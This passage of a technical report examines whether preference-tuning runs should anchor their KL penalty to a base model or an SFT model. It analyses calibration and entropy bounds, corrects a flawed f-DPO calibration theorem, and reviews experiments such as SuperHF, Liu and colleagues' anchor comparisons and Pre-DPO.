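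### The anchor has to be capable

Wang and colleagues also examined the effect of a KL penalty. Their "base model" is a tiny transformer already trained with SFT on random walks through a 100-node network, so it is an SFT anchor in this report's terms. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, but the model eventually produced only one path for each pair of nodes, even in 100 samples. With a penalty, the model kept producing many different paths but made more errors. A higher β strengthened both effects.

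Wang and colleagues derive their explanation from the optimal policy. If the anchor gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common. They conclude that the penalty preserves diversity if the anchor is reasonably capable, but somewhat reduces accuracy.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that this cost varies greatly between tasks. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with the initial policy as the anchor and compared the KL penalty with a method that replays verified solutions found during training:

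| Task and method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty at β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL penalty at β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the anchor had a diversity score of 0.91, and the policy kept that variety with accuracy no lower than replay's. On MathIR, the same β left the policy unable to solve most problems. A base model used as the anchor may resemble the PantryPlan case on story prompts and the MathIR case on plain user requests that it rarely answers.

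### Runs that stop early

All the formulas for π* assume that training finishes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that in practice, PPO and GRPO optimize approximations of the objective, and developers stop after a limited number of steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that using an explicit KL penalty is often little different from stopping training once the model reaches a given distance from the original.

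The chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues probably stopped well before the optimum. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model, then counted the distinct kinds of answer in ten responses. The count was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm, and the differences were well within the margin of error. Semantic diversity fell by about an eighth. At any β below 0.1, if one response scores one point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the anchor's odds of choosing it over the other by more than 22,000, so an optimal policy should have been far more repetitive.

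A run that stops early keeps some diversity that the optimal policy would lose, but the KL penalty may contribute little to this. The policy's outputs may be diverse simply because its weights haven't moved far from where they started. In that case, starting from the base model could matter more than using it as the anchor.

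## How closely nearness to the anchor constrains calibration and entropy

A run that stops early or uses a high β may end with a policy close to its anchor. Closeness alone limits how much the policy's calibration and diversity can differ from the anchor's, whether or not training reached the optimum, but the known bounds are useful only when the divergence is very small.

### A bound on the change in ECE

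Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend DPO to penalties other than the usual KL divergence and call the resulting family of methods f-DPO. They also state a theorem about calibration. For any two policies π₁ and π₂,

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ average over prompts of 2√(2·KL(π₁ ‖ π₂))

If π₂ is a well-calibrated anchor and π₁ stays close to it, the theorem implies that π₁ is also well calibrated. For example, if the KL divergence between them is 0.005 nats on every prompt, π₁'s ECE can exceed π₂'s by at most 0.2.

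The ECE can't exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 when the divergence is 1/8 nat, because 2√(2/8) = 1. Beyond that divergence, the bound gives no information about the ECE. This is true even for the tuned policy in the fruit example, which is 0.16 nats from the SFT model.

Preference tuning can greatly change the probabilities of whole responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports reward margins for DPO models on held-out pairs of translations. The margin is β times the change, due to training, in the log-odds of the better translation over the worse one. At β = 0.1, the average margin was 8.2 on pairs with a clear preference, so training had moved the log-odds by an average of 82 nats. This isn't a KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, and the change in a one-word answer is usually much smaller. But the divergence still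 has to be below 1/8 nat for the theorem to be of any use.

The bound also loosens as training raises the reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during RLHF. For small changes to a policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. The calibration bound is also proportional to √KL, so equal gains in reward loosen it by about the same amount.

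### Two questions that contradict the theorem

The theorem is false for ECE as usually defined. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-point example to show that a tiny change in a model can make its ECE jump, and the same example contradicts the theorem.

Suppose a test has two yes/no questions, and the right answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The anchor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its confidence is always 0.5. It is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.

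The policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.51. Its most probable answer is now always right, but its confidence is only 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49. Its divergence from the anchor is 0.51 ln(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.50) = 0.0002 nats on each question. Under the theorem, ECE can increase by at most 0.04.

More generally, if the policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 + ε, the divergence is about 2ε² and the ECE is 0.5 − ε. As ε approaches zero, so does the divergence, but the ECE approaches 0.5.

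*Beyond Reverse KL* defines ECE using an answer sampled from the policy instead of the policy's preferred answer, but the theorem still fails under this definition. The policy samples a right answer 51 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.51, and a wrong answer 49 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.49. The gap between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.49 in both cases.

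The mistake is in the first lines of the proof, in the paper's appendix. ECE pools all the answers that have the same confidence and compares that confidence with the share of them that are right. The proof makes a separate comparison for each prompt x and answer y and then averages:

average over prompts of Σ π(y|x) · |P(y is right | x) − π(y|x)|

The two quantities are equal if no two prompt–answer pairs share a confidence, or if the errors at each confidence all have the same sign. Neither condition holds for the anchor in the example, because all four of its prompt–answer pairs have a confidence of 0.5 and two of the answers are right and two wrong. These errors cancel under ECE, so the anchor scores 0, but they don't cancel under the proof's formula, which gives 0.5. The policy scores 0.49 under both, so it is slightly better than the anchor by the proof's measure.

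The later steps of the proof are sound, so the bound holds for this per-question error. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a large per-question error. Suppose every question in a set has a definite answer, and "yes" is right for 70 percent of them. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 on all of them is perfectly calibrated but has a per-question error of 0.42.

Sorting answers into bins doesn't remove the jumps either. In the two-question example, the policy gives "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. With ten equal bins, the two values fall in different bins, so the binned ECE for "yes" is 0.49. With eleven, they share the middle bin, so the ECE is 0.

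### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a measure without such jumps. Let f(x) be the probability that a model gives to a fixed answer, such as "yes", on question x. The distance from calibration is

dist(f) = minimum over perfectly calibrated g of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|

In the two-question example, the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both questions. The policy's distance from calibration is therefore 0.01, which reflects how little it has changed.

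A valid bound follows in two steps:

1. Let g be the calibrated predictor nearest to the anchor. The policy's distance from g is at most its distance from the anchor plus the anchor's distance from g. The same argument works with the two models swapped, so their distances from calibration differ by at most the average difference between their probabilities for the answer.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, two policies' probabilities for any answer differ by at most √(KL/2).

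Together these give

|dist(policy) − dist(anchor)| ≤ average over prompts of √(KL/2)

The right-hand side is a quarter of the bound in the f-DPO theorem. It is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 0.5 at 0.5 nats.

The bound leaves little room for improvement. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If "yes" is right half of the time and the policy makes this change on every question, its distance from calibration rises from 0 to 0.1, the most the bound allows.

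The bound can also be checked against the optimal policies for the questions with a 70 percent answer. With the base model as the anchor, the policy starts out perfectly calibrated:

| β | Probability of "yes" | KL from base model (nats) | Bound on distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.245 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

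Less than 0.4 nats is therefore enough to turn a calibrated 70 percent into near certainty.

The bound also limits how much better calibrated a policy can be than its anchor. In the same example, the SFT model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, which is 0.20 away from calibration. Any policy within 0.02 nats of the SFT model on these questions is still at least 0.10 away from calibration.

This result applies only when the answer is fixed in advance. Most studies of language models instead measure confidence in the model's most probable answer, and a tiny change in probabilities can change which answer that is. In the two-question example, the policy's most probable answers are always right, so its confidence in them should be 1, but it is only 0.51. When the anchor is nearly tied between two answers, no bound based on divergence alone can rule out such a jump in calibration error. The GPT-4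 plots avoid this problem because OpenAI included the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one.

Distance from calibration is also hard to measure. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Estimating it takes a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Błasiok and colleagues identify substitutes that are easier to compute, including the smooth calibration error:

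smCE(f) = maximum over w of the average of w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))

Here y is 1 if the fixed answer is right and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that must vary gradually with the probability. The probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get nearly the same weight, so their errors almost cancel, and the policy in the two-question example has a smooth calibration error of about 0.005.

### Entropy in short and long responses

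A similar bound exists for entropy. Let δ be the total variation distance between two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If there are d possible responses, then

|H(policy) − H(anchor)| ≤ δ ln(d − 1) + h(δ)

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). Audenaert, in *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, proved this for quantum states, and ordinary probability distributions are a special case. Pinsker's inequality again gives δ ≤ √(KL/2).

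The bound is informative for short answers. With four possible fruits and a divergence of 0.02 nats, δ is at most 0.1 and the entropy can change by at most 0.1 × ln 3 + 0.33 = 0.43 nats. The base model has 3.6 effective answers, so a policy this close to it must have at least 2.3.

The bound is nearly useless for long responses because there are so many possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5,410. The same δ of 0.1 therefore allows the entropy to change by 541 nats. In the earlier example of stories with four equally likely endings, the choice of ending contributed only 1.39 nats. Guaranteeing a change smaller than that would require a divergence below about a ten-millionth of a nat.

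A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because a policy can lose a lot of entropy while diverging only slightly from the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives one stock reply 90 percent of the time and otherwise writes a story, and the stories have an entropy of 1,000 nats. The anchor's total entropy is about 100 nats. A policy that always gives the stock reply has zero entropy, but its divergence from the anchor is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

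*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* uses a bound of this kind to argue that a KL penalty keeps a policy's entropy close to the base model's. A footnote sketches the proof, with the caveat that the constants may be too large to matter. The sketch also wrongly assumes that the slope of the entropy function is bounded for probabilities between 0 and 1. The slope of p ln p is unbounded as p approaches zero, so a correct bound has to depend on the number of possible responses.

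### The f-DPO calibration experiment

*Beyond Reverse KL* also reports an experiment on divergence and calibration. The team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two responses. They used DPO with the usual KL penalty and with five alternatives, and set β at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. The ECE grew during training, but it grew less when β was higher.

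This is what we would expect if staying close to the anchor protects calibration. But it doesn't test the theorem, because the paper plots ECE against training steps rather than divergence. The policy also presumably started from its anchor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the starting point.

The ECE in this experiment measures calibration on preferences, not facts. For each pair of responses, the team converted the model's scores for the two texts into probabilities that sum to 1, then compared them with people's choices. A model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one response a 70 percent probability, people prefer that response 70 percent of the time. Such a model could still be badly overconfident about the capital of France or the answer to an MMLU question.

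There is also little reason to expect a base model to be calibrated on this measure. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often texts occur, and a common response isn't necessarily the one people prefer. So the result is weak evidence about whether a KL penalty preserves the calibration that makes base models attractive as anchors.

### Training prompts and test prompts

All these bounds use the divergence on the prompts used to measure calibration or entropy. A KL penalty applies to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how far the policy moves on a factual test outside the training data.

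One policy can be close to its anchor on some prompts and far from it on others. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares a model trained to reason about safety with the model it came from. The divergence between them was high throughout the responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. This was intended, but it means a single reported divergence describes a policy only on the prompts used to measure it.

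Some evidence suggests that the distance on training prompts predicts behavior on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and measured how much accuracy it lost on six unrelated benchmarks. Divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 71 percent of the variation in that accuracy loss. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence, it explained 96 percent.

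*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in a similar comparison. The correlation between divergence and lost performance was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean a larger loss. Both papers measured performance, not calibration, so they support only the general idea that a policy that changes little on its training prompts also changes little elsewhere.

Prompt format causes a further problem for a base-model anchor. In the earlier multiple-choice case, where the prompt had no worked examples, the base model gave option B a probability of only 0.24, although B was right 80 percent of the time. A policy within 0.02 nats of this model could give B at most 0.34, which would still be badly underconfident.

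A policy that always answered with a letter and kept the base model's relative probabilities among the letters would give B a probability of 0.8 and be well calibrated. But the base model puts only 30 percent of its probability on the letters, so this policy's KL divergence from the base model would be ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and the KL penalty would discourage it.

### Small averages and large local changes

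Researchers sometimes report the divergence per token, and a low average can hide a large change in the answer. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the identity that connects the two:

KL(whole response) = expected sum over tokens of KL(next token)

Suppose a policy writes 499 tokens of explanation and then "yes" or "no". It writes the explanation exactly as the anchor would but raises the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.9999. The whole response has a divergence of 0.36 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token. Using the per-token average in the calibration bound would suggest that the probability of any answer can change by at most about 0.02, although the probability of "yes" has changed by 0.30.

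Diversity can disappear in the same way. In the earlier story example, a policy that always produced the wedding instead of the other three endings would diverge from its anchor by less than 0.003 nats per token.

Measurements on real models show that the changes are uneven across token positions. On competition math problems, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, was near zero at more than 83 percent of token positions in one version and more than 98 percent in the other. The first version was trained without a KL penalty, so a low average divergence doesn't show that a penalty kept the policy close to the anchor.

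The few changed tokens accounted for the gains in accuracy. When the team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

The average change was largest at the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) similarly found that divergence after DPO was high in the first tokens and fell as the response continued. Factual tests often ask for a letter or a short phrase, so the answer comes in the first few tokens. If the pattern holds for such questions, these tests measure calibration where the policy has moved furthest from its anchor, and an average over long chat responses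 will understate the change in those tokens.

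## Experiments that change the anchor or the starting point

The formulas for the optimal policy predict how much the anchor matters once training has finished, and the bounds on calibration and entropy are useful only for policies that have barely moved. Many real runs fit neither case, so only experiments can show how much the anchor matters in practice. Very few experiments change the anchor alone, and those that do rarely measure calibration or diversity.

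### What a clean test needs

A clean test would run preference optimization twice from the same SFT model, anchoring one run to the base model and the other to the SFT model, with the same reward, prompts and number of steps. Repeating both runs from the base model would show how much the starting weights matter.

Researchers also need to test each anchor at a range of β values, so that they can compare policies with the same average reward. A comparison at the same β is still useful because it would test the formula for exchanging one anchor for another.

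The researchers would have to measure calibration on factual questions and per-input diversity on open-ended prompts, before and after training. They should also report how far each policy has moved from both anchors. If neither policy has moved much from the shared starting point, the two will give similar results whether or not the choice of anchor matters.

When training starts from the SFT model but uses the base model as the anchor, the KL penalty is nonzero from the first step. In the fruit example, an SFT model that answers 99 percent of the time is already at least 2.9 nats from the base model, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards continuing the worksheet, and only the reward for answering opposes it.

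In DPO, the anchor also changes how much each pair of responses counts. The weight of a pair in the gradient is proportional to σ(−m), where

m = β ln [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

When the policy starts at its anchor, m is 0 and the weight σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose instead that the policy starts from the SFT model, the anchor is the base model, and β is 0.1. If SFT raised the log-odds of the preferred response by 20 nats, m starts at 2 and the weight is 0.12. If SFT lowered them by 20 nats, the weight is 0.88. DPO with a base-model anchor would therefore initially give the most weight to the pairs that SFT had made worse.

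No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have cleanly separated the effect of the anchor from that of the starting point. Nearly all published comparisons change both at once, comparing a model that starts from and is anchored to the base model with one that starts from and is anchored to an SFT model.

Habit and software defaults both encourage using one model as both the anchor and the starting point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the KL penalty as a distance from the starting point of the optimization, as if the anchor were always that model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares DPO applied directly to the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DPO applied after SFT. Its configuration files don't name a reference model, so the training library used a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO, and changing the starting point also changed the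 anchor.

### Base anchoring with a different base

In *BAPO* (base-anchored preference optimization), Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) adapted finished assistants to the tastes of particular users, such as a preference for concise or friendly answers. Their main model was Phi-3-mini, which its developers had already trained with SFT and DPO. The "base response" is the answer this assistant gave before the new training, so despite the method's name, its "base" is not a base model in the sense used here.

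The team found that ordinary DPO lowered the probability of these original responses, even though its loss includes a reference model. DPO evaluates the reference model only on the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, so other responses can lose probability without any direct penalty. This matters when using a base model as DPO's anchor, because most of the variety worth preserving is in responses outside the preference dataset.

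BAPO adds a term to the DPO loss for the original response y_b:

max(0, ln [π_ref(y_b)/π(y_b)])

This is positive when the policy gives the response less probability than the reference model does, and zero otherwise. On one set of preferences, DPO lowered Phi-3-mini's average score on an honesty test from 80.3 to 76.0, while BAPO raised it slightly to 80.6. With Gemma-2B, BAPO did little better than DPO on a similar set of tests, where the score fell from 67.4 before training to 64.2 with BAPO and 63.9 with DPO.

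Lee and colleagues did not measure calibration or diversity. The added term does little to protect diversity because it preserves only one response per prompt, y_b. It would not penalize a policy that gave y_b all its probability.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies a KL penalty towards a frozen base model, but only on prompts where further sharpening seems unsafe. Its controls include the same penalty on all prompts, an entropy bonus, and protection for randomly chosen prompts. The experiment tests where to apply the penalty and keeps the anchor fixed, so it can't show whether an SFT anchor would have done worse.

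### SuperHF: two starting points, each its own anchor

An older experiment comes closest to measuring both calibration and output diversity under both anchors. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) used human preferences to train LLaMA-7B from several starting points, including the base model and a version they had fine-tuned on 12,379 instruction demonstrations. In each run, the starting model was also the anchor.

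The SuperHF paper compared RLHF, using PPO, with a simpler method of its own. SuperHF samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, takes one supervised training step on it and repeats. Its loss also includes a KL penalty, KL(anchor ‖ policy), which is the reverse of RLHF's KL(policy ‖ anchor).

To measure calibration, the team took each model's probabilities for the four answer letters on MMLU and rescaled them to sum to 1. They sorted all four probabilities for every question into ten bins and computed the mean squared gap between the average calibration curve and the diagonal. The square roots, in parentheses, show the typical size of the gap:

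| Starting point and anchor | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B base model | 0.0212 (0.146) | 0.0162 (0.127) | 0.0158 (0.126) |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.0081 (0.090) | 0.0102 (0.101) | 0.0050 (0.071) |

The base model started out less well calibrated than the instruction-tuned model, the opposite of what the first premise implies. Every policy trained from the base model was also less well calibrated than every policy trained from the instruction-tuned model. A developer who chose the base anchor to protect calibration would have gotten a less calibrated assistant.

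Two other findings make this result less surprising. Kadavath and colleagues found that small base models are worse calibrated than large ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that one epoch of SFT on varied conversations improved LLaMA-7B's calibration on the same test. Because Mukobi and colleagues rescaled the probabilities over the four letters, uncertainty about the answer format can't account for the base model's error. However, the calibration measure is rough. If each bin counts equally, as the description suggests, a bin with few answers can affect the result as much as a full one. The LLaMA base model also never gave a letter a probability in the top bin, so its score covers fewer bins.

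RLHF made the instruction-tuned model's calibration slightly worse and the base model's slightly better. The base model's improvement is hard to interpret because RLHF did not significantly raise its reward. The team also had great difficulty tuning PPO, and only 15 percent of the RLHF runs in their hyperparameter sweeps raised the reward, compared with 85 percent of the SuperHF runs. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence that successful preference optimization with a base anchor preserves calibration.

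SuperHF improved calibration from both starting points. Mukobi and colleagues suggest this may be because its cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule. But SuperHF trains on responses selected for high reward, so learning to match the frequencies of those responses doesn't necessarily make factual answers calibrated. The reversed KL penalty might also have contributed, and comparing SuperHF with RLHF isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

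The diversity results depend more clearly on β. With no KL penalty, SuperHF from the base model reached the highest reward, but its responses were very similar to one another. At β = 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the similarity stayed almost at the base model's level. Both runs had the same starting point, so the penalty caused the difference.

The team then trained from both starting points with β values from 0 to 0.5 and five random seeds. A wider range of β values gave both high reward and low similarity when training started from the instruction-tuned model. The formulas predict this kind of advantage, since a policy anchored to the base model incurs a KL penalty for learning to answer. But the instruction-tuned policy could also answer from the start, which would make training easier under any anchor.

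Their similarity measure covers only part of what users might mean by variety. It compares responses from the same dataset using METEOR, a score designed to compare a translation with a reference translation. Because the pairs generally answer different prompts, this is closer to across-input diversity than to per-input diversity. The measure can detect a model that apologizes in every reply, as some of the collapsed models did, but it can't show whether a model would give ten different stories in response to one request.

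SuperHF provides evidence that a KL penalty can prevent collapse and that an instruction-tuned model can be the better-calibrated anchor. The differences between its two sets of runs could come from the anchor or the starting point.

### More comparisons with both choices changed

*UpSkill* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic after 50 or 100 warm-up steps. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 or 0.10 prevented entropy collapse and improved accuracy over several attempts, especially after the longer warm-up. This fits the earlier finding that an anchor has to be capable, but the longer warm-up also gave the policy a better starting point. Both models had learned the same task, so the experiment doesn't compare a base model with an assistant.

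With preference pairs, it may also matter how well the anchor fits the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares DPO anchored to an original checkpoint with a two-step method that first fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses and then uses the result as the anchor. The paper reports that ordinary DPO converged slowly and had unstable gradients because the original checkpoint did not match the preference data, and that the two-step method avoided this. However, the two-step method also added training on the preferred responses. An experiment that gave both policies this training and changed only the anchor could separate the two effects.

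*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Diversity fell during training from both models, and reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer training questions than repeated sampling from the starting model. Starting from a base model therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a loss of diversity. Because the two models belong to different families, we can't tell from this experiment which kind of starting point loses more diversity.

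### One starting point, several anchors

Liu and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiments on anchors. They applied DPO to two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2, using 64,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They measured quality with the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

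Lowering β improved the score up to a point when each SFT model was its own anchor. The Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 at β = 0.1, 16.25 at β = 0.01 and 12.36 at β = 0.005. The Tulu model reached its highest score, 10.46, at β = 0.02 and produced degenerate output at β = 0.005. For both models, the best β was well below the 0.1 used to train Zephyr and Tulu 2.

The team then kept the Mistral SFT model as the starting point and changed the anchor. The scores were:

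| β | SFT model as anchor | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as anchor | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not tested | 18.74 | 13.29 |
| 1 | not tested | 20.25 | 9.59 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 |

Changing the anchor spread the scores over 8.6 points at β = 0.1 but only 1.8 points at β = 0.01. This fits the formula for exchanging anchors, in which the effect is proportional to β. The spread grew again at β = 0.005, but by then all three policies had deteriorated, a case the formula doesn't cover.

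The best β also depended on the anchor. It was 0.01 with the SFT model and 1 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Changing the anchor gave a gain of 0.9 points when both used β = 0.01, and 4.0 points when each used its best β.

A more capable anchor didn't always help. The Llama model was the stronger of the two new anchors on the same test, but the Mistral SFT model never did better with it than the best score it got as its own anchor. The pattern reversed for the Tulu model, whose best score was 11.17 with the Llama anchor and only 7.85 with the Mistral anchor, lower than its score before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that an anchor has to be similar to the policy, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining data. Four pairings are too few to establish this, and the team had no measure of similarity to test it.

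By that criterion, a base model should be a compatible anchor for its own SFT model, since the two share an architecture and all their pretraining. But it would also be a weaker assistant than any anchor in the table. Liu and colleagues reported no run with a pretrained base model as the anchor, so their results don't show whether its compatibility or its weakness would matter more.

Two other variants changed the reference term in the loss. One removed the anchor, so that the reward in the DPO loss was β ln π(y). Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. Anchoring to a uniform distribution over responses, the most diverse anchor possible, would have the same effect. This variant's best score was 12.84, at β = 100, compared with 16.25 for ordinary DPO. Its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for ordinary DPO. A uniform distribution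 puts most of its probability on nonsense, so an anchor's entropy is a poor guide to its value.

The other variant, which used the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt, scored 13.63. This anchor still favors fluent text but can't favor text that answers the question. A base model given a plain user request falls between these cases, since it uses the prompt but doesn't reliably treat it as a request.

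*Pre-DPO* (2025) also holds the starting point fixed. It trains a policy with DPO or a similar method, then returns to the initial model and runs DPO with the trained policy as the anchor. The paper reports consistent performance gains and attributes them to better weighting of the data. The formula for m shows how this can work. If the first round raised the log-odds of a preferred response by 20 nats, then at β = 0.1 that pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.88. If the first round lowered them by 20 nats, the pair starts at 0.12, which may reduce the influence of mislabeled pairs. If SFT and preference optimization favor the same responses, a base anchor would tend to change the weights in the opposite direction.

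The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that an anchor can override the starting point. The developers first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, by reinforcement learning. They then started a second stage from the resulting checkpoint but kept the original model as the anchor. With β at 0.001, the policy's divergence from the anchor fell rapidly towards zero, and its score on a competition math test stopped improving significantly.

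This small β had a strong effect, although a similar β has almost none in the one-word examples. One likely reason is that reasoning responses contain thousands of tokens, and the penalty applies to all of them. The experiment used a fine-tuned model as its anchor and measured only accuracy and divergence. Still, it suggests that when a run starts from an SFT model and uses a base anchor, the penalty could undo the SFT training before the policy learns much from the reward.

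### How an SFT anchor passes on its preferences

The ratio rule implies that a narrow anchor will produce a narrow policy unless the reward offsets the narrowness. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They ask whether a policy trained with a reward model that perfectly represents the range of human preferences will reproduce that range.

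For two responses and β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are the anchor's odds multiplied by the reward model's odds. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, but an SFT anchor gives tea a probability of 1 percent and coffee 99 percent. The optimal policy chooses tea 2.3 percent of the time. If a base-model anchor gave tea 30 percent, the policy would choose tea half the time. Neither policy matches the 70 percent preference, but the less extreme anchor keeps both answers common.

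At a lower β, the reward can reverse the outcome. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, the SFT-anchored policy chooses tea 98 percent of the time. The policy is still almost deterministic, but now because of the reward. How diverse the anchor is therefore matters most at a high β.

Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, with one SFT anchor for each. They sampled two responses per prompt and calculated each response's share of the pair's total probability. Under the anchor, the shares were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They present this as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice.

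The measurement doesn't show that SFT had narrowed the anchor. As the paper notes, the probability of a response falls roughly exponentially with its length. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a response of 100 tokens is about 22,000 times as likely as one of 110 tokens, although both may be typical of the model. A highly varied base model would also give most pairs of long responses very unequal probabilities. The experiment had no base anchor for comparison, so it supports the general rule but not the claim that SFT anchors are worse.

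Their alternative method keeps the usual KL penalty for responses that are unlikely under the anchor and replaces it with an entropy bonus for the rest. For Llama 2 at β = 0.1, the reported entropy was 0.92 with the usual penalty and between 0.82 and 0.90 with the alternative. Removing much of the anchor's influence didn't raise entropy in this run. The policies had stayed close to the SFT model, with reported divergences of 0.05 to 0.11, so the starting point may have determined most of the result.

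Liu and colleagues also measured more directly how an anchor's preferences persist, by checking how often the Mistral policy gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The SFT model did so for 43.5 percent of the pairs. DPO at β = 0.1 shifted the odds toward the preferred response in 71.8 percent of the pairs, but the trained policy ranked only 49.5 percent correctly, because in many pairs the shift was too small to reverse the SFT model's order. At β = 0.005, the policy ranked 70.4 percent correctly, but its answers were worse than at β = 0.01.

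The loss used to train an SFT anchor partly determines how much narrowness it can pass on. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated token at the expense of all the others. The paper proposes a loss called GEM, whose simplest form stops raising that probability once the demonstrated token is the most likely one. In tests on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM produced more diverse outputs than cross-entropy and performed about as well on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues did not use the resulting models as KL anchors, but training two SFT models from the same base model and data, one with each loss, would provide two anchors that differ mainly in diversity.

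### What RL-Zero shows about anchors

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models stayed nearly as diverse as the base model without any KL penalty, so they can't show what a base anchor would add. Several features of their training could explain why they stayed diverse.

They started from the base model and therefore had no SFT, so these two explanations are hard to separate. The effect of skipping SFT also depends on what the data would have contained, since Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can increase or decrease diversity. A model trained on varied human responses and then given the same reinforcement learning might have stayed just as diverse.

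The starting point seems to affect how reinforcement learning changes diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that it removed far more diversity on grade-school math from the Instruct line than from the base model, but slightly raised the Think line's average diversity. The runs from the base model (RL-Zero) used different training prompts from the other two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

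A narrow reward could also have protected diversity outside the rewarded area, because it didn't push the model to change there. The RL-Zero models' stories, which barely changed, fit this explanation. Diversity fell more within the rewarded area. On code tasks, the model trained on code rewards kept 90 percent of the base model's diversity, while the one trained on general rewards kept 100 percent.

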